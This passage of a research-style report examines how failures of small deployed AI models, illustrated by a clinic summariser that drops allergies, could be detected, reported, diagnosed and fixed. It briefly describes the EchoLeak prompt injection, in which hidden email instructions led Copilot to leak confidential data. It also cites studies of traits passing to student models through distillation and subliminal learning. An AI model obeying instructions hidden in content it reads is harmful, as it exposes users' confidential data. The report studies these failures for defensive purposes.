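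The share of failures that were silent varied widely by kind. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, but all five evaluation failures were. The evaluation result follows from Bajaj's definition of an evaluation failure as a breakdown of the system that should detect other failures. Excluding those five cases lowers the silent share to 14 of 31, or 45%.

Bajaj worked alone when labelling the incidents. A second engineer sorted 20 of them by type and agreed with Bajaj's labels every time, but did not check which were silent. Incidents that reach a court or regulator also tend to be severe. The sources include the case of a lawyer who cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT, and the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system. Neither resembles a failure of a small model on a clinic's server. The dataset also has 14 invented incidents based on patterns in companies'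 failures, but Bajaj leaves these out of the 53%.

The figure therefore can't show how often small models fail silently, but it does show that counting only automatic alerts can miss serious failures. Staff reports would include some of these, but Potts and Sudhof found that most failures drew no visible reaction from users, which suggests that staff would miss many too.

### Failures that averages hide

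Sharing statistics can also make a fault harder to see. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (Oh and Bui, 2026) examines systems in which operators adapt a model to their own data and send a central server only the changes to the model. The server averages these changes and returns an updated model to every operator. Secure aggregation may hide each operator's changes from the server.

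Oh and Bui describe six ways in which such a model could deteriorate unnoticed. It could become more biased, or more confident in wrong answers. It could serve some operators much worse than others, lose general abilities while learning a narrow task, or perform badly on unfamiliar data. Its safety behaviour could also weaken gradually, because each round of training starts from the previous average and small losses can accumulate.

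Suppose ten of the 200 clinics receive many letters in Portuguese, and an update reduces the accuracy of their summaries from 95% to 75%. Average accuracy across all the clinics falls only to 94%, which looks like ordinary variation. The ten clinics might notice, but whoever runs the server would have little reason to investigate.

Existing tests don't fill this gap. None of the 12 benchmarks that Oh and Bui reviewed covers both federated systems and model behaviour. The six for federated systems mostly measure how well training works and reveal little about the model's behaviour. The other six measure bias, safety and similar properties, but require direct access to the model, which a federated system is designed to prevent.

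Oh and Bui argue about what could go wrong, but they ran no experiments and give no evidence of how often it does. They also acknowledge that their benchmark ratings involve subjective judgement. The clinics' summariser isn't trained this way, so only the problem of averages applies to it.

The server could solve part of that problem by counting the clinics with accuracy below 80% instead of computing the average. The count would rise from zero to ten, a change that would still be visible with Laplace noise at ε = 1. But someone would again have to choose the right statistic in advance, and each clinic would have to measure its own accuracy.

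### What investigators need

Explaining a failure usually takes more than a count. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agents' failures into three groups. They can lie in the system, such as its training data or standing instructions, in the context, such as an unclear request or a faulty tool, or in the agent's own errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The paper then matches these causes to the evidence that could reveal them. Much of this evidence would also help to explain a bad summary, and some of it contains nothing about patients.

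| Evidence | What it might reveal in the clinics | Patients' details? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and product versions | The fault affects only one vendor's version | No |
| Record of changes | The fault began after an update | No |
| Vendor's standing instructions | The model was told to ignore text after the signature | No |
| Settings | How to repeat the run that produced the fault | No |
| Letter and summary | The allergy was in a table that the model overlooked | Yes |
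| Tool actions, if the model can search patients' records | The search failed or found the wrong patient | Usually |

Ezell and colleagues would include the versions, non-sensitive settings and redacted logs in the incident report. Developers and operators would keep the complete logs and show them to investigators if a case deserved closer study. Someone would still have to store the conversations, though the developer wouldn't need to receive all of them.

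For attacks on agents, Pustozerova and colleagues want a longer record that includes everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, every tool use, how much freedom the agent had, and who delegated the task. They distinguish between evidence that operators should keep and evidence that they should disclose, partly because an attacker might cause an incident just to force the victim to publish a revealing report. A clinic whose model only summarises letters would need few of these records, but it would need many more if the model could also send email.

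EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that people can know what happened in a failure without knowing why. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it. But Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request, or had recognized the difference and obeyed them anyway. They say investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and details of the fix to judge whether it was adequate. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

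Sometimes the best clue to a failure's cause is outside the conversation. During the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, customers who used the models through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, which pointed to a fault in the product around the models, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In one case, described in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic had meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. A reader of the conversation would see the forgetfulness, but a record of when the user had been away would be a better clue to its cause.

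Reading conversations doesn't guarantee a diagnosis. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, one of three bugs could make a prompt fail on one attempt and work on the next, and its effects changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic never reproduced this bug on its Sonnet 4 model, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Users' examples did help to isolate the problems, because the three bugs had produced a confusing mix of symptoms.

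The missing allergies could have a cause of either kind. If the vendor's program passes only the first 3,000 words of each letter to the model, a table at the end of a longer letter would never reach it. Someone could discover this from a log of word counts, without seeing any of the text. Bajaj lists silent truncation among common faults and suggests a warning when the text fills more than 85% of the space available. If the model received the whole letter but missed the table, someone would probably have to read a letter to think of that explanation, though that person could work at the clinic.

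### Asking for a few conversations

A developer could start with a count and ask for examples only if the count rises. Most letters would then stay private, and clinics would know why the developer wanted the rest. But a protected total doesn't reveal which clinics have the fault, so the developer would have to ask all 200, perhaps through their vendors. A clinic that replied with an example would give up the anonymity the count had provided.

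The developer might also receive very few examples. If staff notice two omissions a week and 10% of the affected clinics agree to share the letter, the developer gets one letter every five weeks. If 1% agree, it gets about one a year. The clinics that agree may differ from the rest, for example by having simpler letters or worrying less about lawsuits.

The letters must still exist when the developer asks for them. A clinic that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost about two thirds of a quarter's cases by the time a quarterly count came out. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a limited period and extending that period when an investigation begins. For quarterly counts, the period would need to be longer than three months.

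Under one informal proposal, start-ups that monitor companies' AI agents for unintended behaviour would ask their customers for permission to share each case they find, perhaps with only a few research centres. Customers might refuse because the records contain their code or other private data, so the proposal also includes looking for cases in open-source projects, where the code is already public. According to the proposal, even a 1% rate of consent might be worthwhile. It also argues that redacted examples would be much less useful unless researchers could reproduce the behaviour from them.

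This could work for small models that write software in public, but hospital letters have no public equivalent. It would also suit striking misbehaviour better than rare omissions. Researchers can learn a good deal from one record of an agent deleting a database, but an allergy missing from one letter could have many explanations.

### Invented letters and local tests

A clinic could turn a real letter into an invented one by replacing the patient's name, then the diagnosis, then the drugs, and running the model again after each change. If the omission persisted to the end, the clinic would have a test case with no real patient in it. If it disappeared after one change, staff would have learned what triggers it.

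This method needs a fault that recurs reliably. If the original letter triggered the omission in only half of the runs, staff would need about five correct summaries in a row before concluding that a change had removed the fault, and they would still miss a remaining fault about 3% of the time. Local models make this easier because the clinic can hold constant both the model version and the setting that controls random word choices. Software could automate much of the work, but someone would still have to check that the invented letter contained no identifying details.

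The developer could also send the clinics a scanner instead of asking for their letters. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses this term for any automated method of finding patterns in logs. The scanner could compare each stored summary with the patient's record, note where the letter mentioned the allergy, and return only totals.

In six months, the clinics would accumulate about 520,000 letters and 260 omissions. Suppose 5% of the letters list the allergy below the signature and all the omissions come from these. The scanner would find 260 omissions among these 26,000 letters and none among the other 494,000. Even if the developer split a total epsilon of 1 per letter across 20 such questions, Laplace noise would change each count by only about 28, so the developer could confirm the cause without seeing a letter.

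A scanner also tests the version the clinic uses, including any changes the vendor made. But the clinic would have to let outside software read its letters, so it would want to inspect the code and block the scanner's internet connection. The larger limitation is that the scanner can't look for a signature until someone suspects it. One nurse could read three faulty summaries and describe the pattern, and the scanner could then check for it across all 200 clinics.

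### An experiment that could settle the question

Pustozerova and colleagues list as an open question how much information a report needs for others to reproduce an incident, without the report becoming too much work. Researchers could investigate this by planting faults in some copies of a small open-weight model and having simulated clinics use all the copies on invented letters. Some faults would come from the model's training and others from compression, a vendor's instructions or a limit on the length of letters. The copies without faults would let the researchers measure false alarms.

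Teams of engineers would then try to find and repair the faults without knowing what kinds to expect. One team would receive only protected counts. Another would also receive versions and settings, a third could send scanners to the clinics as well, and a fourth could read everything. The researchers would record how many faults each team detected, how many it explained correctly, how long it took, and whether the repairs worked on new letters. Meanwhile, privacy specialists would try to identify the invented patients from what each team received.

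If engineers could explain 80% of the faults with full logs but only 50% with scanners, about 40 faults for each team would usually be enough to detect the difference. A gap that large would strengthen the case for asking clinics to share some of their letters. If the team with scanners did almost as well as the other, developers would have little reason to collect conversations. Invented letters are probably tidier than real ones, so the researchers should repeat the comparison in a few volunteer clinics, whose own staff could read the real letters and check the engineers' explanations.

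## Whether those who run small models would report

Counts, scanners and invented letters all depend on someone at the clinic reporting the failure. That person has to notice it, trace it to the model, know whom to tell, and decide that telling them is worth the trouble. Most of the evidence on how often people report failures comes from medicine, where researchers can compare reports with patients' records.

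### Where reports get lost

Hospitals overlook much of the harm their patients suffer. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services identified 299 cases of harm among 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. It later asked hospitals about 266 of these cases. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 49% of the 266 had never entered the hospital's incident reporting or surveillance systems. Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that staff had not considered the event to be harm in 46% of the missed cases. The nearest evidence from AI is Potts and Sudhof's finding that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of failures.

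Evidence on tracing failures to the model comes from AI itself, though mostly from regulated medical devices. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) describes a study of all reports about AI devices in the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) database from 2010 to 2023, most of which described the error only as a "malfunction". Yu and colleagues traced most of the failures they studied in open models to the user's software, hardware, settings or commands. A nurse who finds an allergy missing might therefore blame the scanner or the vendor's program, and could be right. Neither study measured how often people blame the wrong thing.

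Many health workers also don't know where to send a report. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* describes a survey of about 250 US physicians. Asked why they might not report harm from a drug or device to the FDA, 68% said they didn't know how and 55% said they didn't know they should. *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* found that over 66% of intensive-care nurses at a Saudi hospital had experienced errors with medical devices, but only 2% could name the national reporting system. Those nurses had a national system to report to, whereas a nurse with a faulty AI summary would have to choose between the vendor, an unknown developer and a new service such as FLARE-AI.

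People who know where to report may still decide against it. The US physicians cited lack of time as often as not knowing how to report. *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* lists fear of blame and doubts about whether reporting works among the other possible barriers. Across the surveys combined in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, about 45% of health workers had encountered harm or a fault involving a medical device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The surveys differed widely. The share of events reported could also be much lower than 17%, because someone who reported only one event in 20 would still count as having reported.

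### The AI Incident Database's experience

Companies that build AI products have the staff to investigate failures, but also more to lose in court. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that companies and governments would collect and share incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that this had not happened in the way he hoped.

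He blames tort law, which lets people sue others for harming them. A plaintiff has to prove harm, and an incident record documents it. If the company also records the cause, it may have to give that explanation to the plaintiff's lawyers. The companies that best understand AI failures therefore have the strongest reason not to document them.

McGregor's main example is a verdict from 25 March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent for designing social media platforms that harm young people, according to Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026). The jury awarded $6 million, with Meta liable for $4.2 million and Google for $1.8 million. About 2,000 other lawsuits were pending, KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's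 *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports. In August, Meta agreed to pay more than $18 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026).

The trial supports McGregor's point about records. The plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury internal documents about Meta's efforts to attract children and teenagers. The companies' lawyers stressed that the plaintiff's therapist had never documented social media as a factor in her problems. A clinic manager could conclude that keeping a list of missing allergies would help a plaintiff, and that having no list would help the clinic's defence.

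But the case concerned social media, and Meta's documents were not safety reports it had shared with anyone. The verdict also can't explain why companies contributed so little in the seven years before it. McGregor bases his account on long experience and many conversations, not a survey of companies, so fear of lawsuits may be only one of several reasons.

He notes that many companies already collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without the label "incident". The clinic might therefore report a missing allergy to a vendor's support desk even if it would never submit one to an incident database. People may be more willing to write under the milder label, but a court could still read what they wrote.

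### Voluntary and mandatory reporting

Under-reporting is severe whether or not the law requires a report. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the drug reactions found by intensive checking with those sent to spontaneous reporting systems, which rely mainly on health workers' initiative. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

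Studies in Canada and the US show what happens when reporting is mandatory. Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024), in *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, examined 500 randomly chosen patient records from a Canadian heart and lung hospital, half from 2018 and 2019 and half from 2020 and 2021, after a law made hospitals report serious drug reactions. In the US, HHS OIG checked twice whether known cases of harm had reached the authorities, first in a 2012 study covered by O'Reilly (2012) in *Most hospital adverse events not reported to state systems*, and later in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

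| Events | Duty to report? | Number reported |
|---|---|---|
| 140 serious drug reactions in Canada, 2018–2019 (Lavallée and colleagues) | No, until mid-December 2019 | 0 |
| 162 serious drug reactions in Canada, 2020–2021 (Lavallée and colleagues) | Yes | 0 |
| 35 cases of harm in US hospitals (O'Reilly) | Yes | 3 (9%) |
| 15 cases of harm that US hospitals had recorded internally (HHS OIG) | Yes | 5 (33%) |
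| 79 cases of harm that US hospitals had recorded internally (HHS OIG) | No | 7 (9%) |

The last two rows are the best evidence that a duty to report helps. If it made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. But authorities tend to require reports of the worst events, which hospitals might be more willing to report even without a duty.

The Canadian zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. The hospital's own register listed 76 reports from about 32,000 hospital stays after the law took effect. If serious reactions were as common in all those stays as in the sample, staff reported about one in 270. At that rate, a sample of 162 reactions would have a 55% chance of containing no reports, so the law may have had an effect too small for the study to detect. Lavallée and colleagues also counted any undesirable medical event in a patient taking medicine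 as a reaction unless another cause was proven, and doctors may not have suspected the drug in many of these cases.

A duty to report does little about failures that nobody notices. In the 2012 study, most unreported cases went unreported because hospital officials didn't know about them. State reporting requirements also covered only 12% of the cases of harm, according to HHS OIG.

US hospitals also have a duty to report device failures, but Price puts manufacturers' share of the FDA's reports at almost 97%, higher than the estimate Wei and Heim cite. In Israel, the companies that register devices file 70–80% of reports and medical institutions file 3.3–8.6%, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*. Some of the companies' reports presumably began as complaints from hospitals. For small models, the closest equivalent is a complaint to the vendor's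 support desk.

### Whether small organisations report less

Studies of drug reactions don't show that clinics report less than hospitals, even though a clinic has no safety department. The 2006 review found no significant difference in under-reporting between studies of general practices and studies of hospitals. For more serious reactions, the median rate of under-reporting was 80% in five studies of general practices and 95% in five studies of hospitals, but ten studies are too few to show that general practices report more.

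US nursing homes, which are often smaller than hospitals, failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalisation, according to a 2025 study listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page. Their record is much better than the hospitals', probably because a fall that sends a resident to hospital is much harder to miss than an omission in a summary.

Small organisations may still be at a disadvantage in reporting AI failures. Price points out that the US duty to report device failures covers hospitals and nursing homes but not physicians' offices. He adds that insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring, so health systems with little money may be unable to do it. General practices also had established schemes for reporting drug reactions, but the clinics have no equivalent for AI summaries.

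### What one clinic gains from a report

The organisation that shares an incident bears most of the burden, while others receive most of the benefit. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quote this argument from a 2020 paper on trustworthy AI development, which focused mainly on damage to a developer's reputation. The argument applies to clinics even if nobody's reputation suffers.

Suppose each missing allergy costs a clinic $200 on average, including the time to correct it and the small chance of an injury claim. The 200 clinics have about 520 omissions a year, so the fault costs them about $104,000 a year. Suppose the developer needs ten reports to find and repair the fault, and each report takes two hours of staff time, worth $100. Together, the clinics would spend $1,000 on reports and save about $104,000 in the first year.

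Each report contributes a tenth of the repair, worth $10,400. The clinic that sends it spends $100 and receives one two-hundredth of that value, or $52, while the other 199 clinics together gain $10,348 without paying anything. Each clinic would therefore do best to wait for the others to report.

Legal risk further discourages reporting. If a report adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a claim that costs the clinic $200,000, the expected cost of reporting rises by $200, to $300. The possible lawsuit then matters more than the time it takes to report.

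| Who might report | Likely gain | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Fewer mistakes to catch | Time, and possibly blame |
| Clinic | $52 | $100 of staff time, plus legal risk |
| Vendor with 20 clinics | Up to $1,040, if it values its customers' savings as its own | $100 of staff time, plus the risk of losing customers |
| Independent researcher | Credit, or a payment if someone offers one | Many hours of testing without real letters |

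The vendor has the best reason to report, but the risk of losing a customer could outweigh it. If each clinic pays $5,000 a year, a 25% chance that one leaves after hearing about the fault would cost the vendor an expected $1,250, more than it would gain from reporting. A confidential report to the developer would carry less risk than a public one.

### Which remedies would change the decision

Legal protection would remove the $200 of legal risk, but the clinic would still spend $100 to gain $52. It also wouldn't help staff who don't notice a failure or don't know where to report it. Immunity can encourage reports, as it has in aviation, but pilots have a well-known place to send them. Legal protection would probably help vendors and developers more, because they have the most to fear from the lawsuits McGregor describes.

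McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could improve a vendor's product, but the developer and other vendors would learn nothing. He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, which are politically easier to collect, but a scheme limited to security would not cover a failure such as a missing allergy. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of events and create a path to federal reporting.

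Automatic drafting would help with the two obstacles that the physicians mentioned most often. The vendor's program could fill in the model version, the settings and the recipient, and leave the nurse to describe the mistake and check for private details. If a report then took 15 minutes instead of two hours, the cost would fall to $12.50, well below the clinic's $52 gain. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* suggests a similar one-click button in medical AI products that connects directly to the regulator's forms. Automatic drafts would also contain more detail than "malfunction". They would help with unnoticed failures only if an automatic check, such as a comparison with the patient's record, started the draft.

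Payment could close the remaining gap cheaply. Ten payments of $250 would total $2,500, against savings of $104,000, and would more than cover the clinics' time and legal risk. Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote a 2020 submission to the European Commission that proposed but did not test such bounties for developers, users and outsiders. Payment would also attract false reports, so the payer should probably require an invented letter that reproduces the fault. The developer of a free model earns nothing from the clinics, so a vendor or public body might have to pay.

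Feedback takes little effort and addresses the belief that reporting is pointless. Wei and Heim found that some railway companies left their voluntary scheme because they thought it ineffective. In the survey of physicians, 85% said they would probably report harm to their own health system and 67% to the FDA, which suggests that people prefer a recipient they know. A nurse may send another report if the vendor tells her what it changed, but she would need some other reason to send the first one.

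Insurers and large customers could pay for monitoring or make it a condition of a contract. But a hospital group that bought from the vendor with the fewest reports would reward vendors for not looking for faults, and an insurer that raised premiums after each report would discourage reporting. A better contract would require the vendor to run regular checks and disclose the results, however many faults it found.

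### What a low count can hide

Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises makers of medical software, searched US records for stand-alone AI products and found 244 authorised devices, including cancer detectors, in categories that had never received a report of harm or a recall. Hardian considers it unlikely that these products are all unused or flawless, and concludes that makers and users don't report the products' mistakes.

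Products with many reports aren't necessarily worse. The maker of RayStation, a program for planning radiotherapy, itself reported small problems over 90 times, and none of them led to a recall. The maker of HeartFlow, which analyses blood flow in the heart, regularly reviews its results and reports possible errors. Price cites a finding that five devices accounted for 98% of reports about medical AI, which is more likely to reflect differences in reporting effort than in safety.

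Receiving no reports proves little. If people report 6% of failures, as in the median study of drug reactions, there is a 29% chance that 20 failures will produce no reports. The chance of at least one report reaches 95% only after 49 failures.

A safer model can also have more reports than a dangerous one. Suppose one summariser omits 520 allergies a year and staff report 2% of them, producing about ten reports. Another omits only 52, but an automatic check and a reporting button raise the share reported to 60%, producing about 31. To compare the models fairly, someone would have to check random samples of each model's summaries against the original letters, much as HHS OIG looked for harm itself instead of relying on hospitals' reports.

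## Whether small-model failures help large developers, and whether fixes come back

When a clinic reports that its model omitted an allergy, it spends staff time in the hope of getting a better model. It benefits only if the developer can learn from the failure and the fix reaches the clinic's server. A large developer has a further reason to want the report if its frontier models have the same weakness.

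Small and large models can share a failure because they learned from the same data, the small one trained on the large one's outputs, or the developer gave both the same safety training. Other failures occur only in the small model, which may be too small for the task or may have problems caused by compression, fine-tuning or a faulty setup.

### How similar the mistakes are

Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen at random. Sharing a developer raised the figure by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Agreement was also higher between models of similar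 size and between accurate models, so a small model's errors are less useful for predicting a frontier model's errors than another frontier model's would be.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other. The graders overrated weaker models because they marked shared wrong answers as correct, and the overrating was sometimes worse when both models came from the same company. If Google used Gemini to check Gemma's summaries, it could easily miss failures the two models share. A nurse who compares the summary with the letter could catch them.

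*CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison of model sizes. The researchers gave about 15,000 maths questions to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o-mini sort the mistakes into types, such as misreading the problem or skipping a step. They then did the same with the 72-billion-parameter version and with small and large Llama models.

| Models compared | Rank correlation of mistake types | Shared among the ten most common |
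|---|---|---|
| Three small Qwen models and Qwen 72B | 0.91 | 9 |
| Three small Llama models and Llama 70B | 0.88 | 9 |
| Small Llama models and Qwen 72B | 0.46 | 4 |
| Small Qwen models and Llama 70B | 0.43 | 4 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that both models made the same types of mistake in the same order of frequency. If the questions alone determined the mistakes, the last two rows would look like the first two. But two models can make the same types of mistake most often and still fail on different questions.

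Wu and colleagues then put the small models' mistakes into the large model's prompt as warnings. The small models' wrong answers alone raised Qwen 72B's average score on four maths tests from 56.8% to 57.3%. Critiques that explained each mistake, chosen to match the large model's likely weaknesses, raised it to 59.9%. This suggests that a developer would learn more from a nurse's explanation of what went wrong than from the bad summaries alone. The gain was modest, though, and on a slightly wider set of tests, asking Qwen 72B each question five times and taking the most common answer worked almost as well without any failure data.

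Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether belonging to the same family matters:

- *Cliff Tokens* (2026) looked for single words, or parts of words, that sent a maths answer wrong. Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters shared the errors that one of them made with confidence. Where a model had been uncertain, the other size was less likely to make the same error.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models for rough numerical estimates. Errors by different models had a correlation of 0.59, but models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike.
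- *FailureScope* (2026) predicted one model's failures from those of others. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the most similar model's record scored 0.88. Another version of the method scored only 0.51 for Yi-34B, an older open model with few published test results.

The first of these findings suggests a simple check for the clinics. Staff could run a faulty letter several times, and an omission that recurred every time would be more likely to appear in other sizes of the model. This is a guess, since hospital letters are very different from maths problems.

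*Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that developers already use experiments on small models to choose training data and settings for large ones. The paper warns that these experiments are sometimes unreliable, partly because on some tests only large models do better than chance. *Position* (2025) argues more confidently that models of different sizes represent concepts in similar ways, so a correction found in a model with one billion parameters should also work in one with 70 billion. This prediction applies to corrections that act on a model's internal workings, and few failure reports from clinics would include such a correction.

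### A flaw in both Gemma and Gemini

One well-documented flaw affects both the open-weight Gemma models and their developer's hosted Gemini models. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models from seven families tasks that included unsolvable number puzzles, and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration or despair. Over 70% of the longest conversations with Gemma 27B reached a score of at least 5, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini Flash also criticised itself harshly, though it stayed coherent.

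Outsiders could look for the cause because Gemma's weights are open. Before instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, Gemma was about as prone to such language as Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another developer. Instruction training then made the problem worse in Gemma and better in the other two. When the researchers had each model continue a calm passage, Gemma introduced strong frustration 2% of the time before instruction training and 6% of the time after it.

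Soligo and colleagues repaired Gemma by training it on 280 pairs of replies, one calm and one frustrated, to prefer the calm one. Across all their tests, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the model's scores on maths and reasoning tests did not drop. They could not try the repair on Gemini, or examine Gemini before its instruction training, because Google does not release its weights.

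Google could try those 280 pairs on Gemini. But this case doesn't show that reports from local users reveal flaws in large models, because users had already complained about Gemini in 2025. It also concerns a striking behavior that anyone can provoke, and Gemma 27B is larger than most small deployed models.

### What a small model inherits from its teacher

Many small models learn partly by distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The smaller Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were trained this way, according to *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026). A fault in the student might therefore help the developer find a fault in the teacher.

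Some evidence suggests that faults pass down in this way. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that students disproportionately copy a teacher's wrong answers, and that this effect grows as they rely more on the teacher. *Imprinting* (2026) trained students on correct answers to ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions, so checking those answers for accuracy would not have revealed a problem. A student whose teacher tolerated risks to people still made riskier choices, while a student with a cautious teacher chose the safer option.

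But a student's fault doesn't always come from its teacher. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models gave stereotyped replies to 10.50% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.91% for ordinary instruction-trained models. Toxic replies rose only from 17.72% to 20.28%, and leaks of private information became rarer. The teacher may have passed on the stereotypes, or the training may have amplified weak ones. Security flaws also transfer unpredictably. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* notes that a hidden behaviour may not reach the student if the training data never reveal it.

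In "subliminal learning", a student model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues told a teacher model to love a certain animal, had it generate 10,000 lists of numbers, and trained a student on them. When the animal was the wolf, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students can also pick up related traits.

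The effect is fragile. When Nief and colleagues replaced or removed the standing instructions used in training, the same student mentioned wolves in only 13–20% of its answers. Llama 3.1 showed no effect, and neither did models the team fine-tuned in full instead of with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, so it is weak evidence of what Gemma inherits from a much larger teacher. The effect matters more to a vendor that uses a model to write practice letters and then fine-tunes a copy of the same model on them.

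### Failures that begin after release

Vendors can add faults that the developer's own copy doesn't have. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) points out that compression, including distillation, can change a model's social biases without affecting its scores on standard tests. Quantisation could in principle cause omissions in the same way, but direct evidence is scarce. According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning can also weaken safety training, even when nobody intends it to. Yu and colleagues found that other faults come from the operator's setup.

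The clinics' vendor could run one set of invented letters through a series of models to find out where in the series allergies start to go missing. Every letter would list an allergy below the signature, and the model is assumed to miss that allergy in 1 in 100 such letters.

| Model tested | Likely cause if the omissions stop here | Who could use the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model, outside the vendor's program | The program cuts off or rearranges the letter | That vendor's customers |
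| Original small model, unmodified | Compression or fine-tuning | Vendors who modified it in a similar way |
| Larger model from the same family | The small model's limited capacity | Anyone who uses the small version |
| Developer's hosted frontier model | Something specific to the open family | The family's developer and users |

If the omissions also appeared in the hosted model, the developer would have a reason to fix its most valuable product. Only the vendor could run the first test, but anyone could run the second and third with open weights.

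Each step would again need about 300 letters. A larger model might still have the fault but show it less often. If it missed the allergy in one of every 5,000 letters that list it below the signature, the developer would need to test 15,000 of those letters for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Without the clinics' clue, the developer would have to test about 300,000 ordinary letters, because only one in 20 lists an allergy below the signature. A small model can therefore help a large developer even when it fails far more often, because the developer can use its failures to choose what to test.

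### How a fix reaches the clinic

A fix can come back to the clinic in several forms, and most of them require work from the vendor.

| Form of the fix | What someone has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Install it, then repeat the compression, fine-tuning and testing | It may introduce new faults |
| Changed setting | Raise a length limit or reword an instruction | It works only if the fault lies there |
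| Published warning | Work out whether the clinic's product contains the model | The fault remains |
| Local test | Run it on the version in use | It finds the fault but doesn't repair it |

A model built into a phone or browser is the easiest to fix, because the software's supplier can replace it in an update. Downloaded weights are harder to fix because the developer can't update the copies. It can publish a better version or delete the old one from Hugging Face, but a copy on a clinic's server will keep working, even without an internet connection, and anyone with a copy can upload it again. Casper and colleagues put downloads of one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at over three million a month.

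Clinics may also prefer to keep a version because they have already tested it, or because a significant change would end its exemption from the AI Act's high-risk rules.

Nobody has measured how long old versions remain in use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models from before 2023 still drew a disproportionate share of downloads, but attributed much of this to automated software. For example, automated tests for the program vLLM repeatedly downloaded a small model called OPT-125M. The study's main analysis therefore counts only downloads of models less than a year old, which makes it better at tracking new models than at finding old ones. Its list of popular uploads from August 2024 to August 2025 also includes two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, presumably because someone uploaded the old model again, which made it look new. A clinic that downloaded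 a model in 2024 and still uses it every day would appear only once in the download records.

Slow updates would greatly reduce what the clinics gain from reporting. Suppose the developer releases a complete fix and, at the end of each month, a tenth of the clinics still using the old version replace it. After a year, 56 of the 200 clinics would still have the old version. The clinics would have about 311 omissions in that year, compared with 520 without a fix. At $200 per omission, they would save about $42,000, compared with $104,000 if every clinic updated immediately. If the vendors updated all their customers within a month, the clinics would save about $95,000.

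### Why a bad habit rarely has a patch

Ordinary software has a well-established way to announce a security flaw. An advisory names the product, the affected versions, the severity and the version that fixes the flaw. An administrator checks the installed version and updates it if necessary, without needing to understand the flaw.

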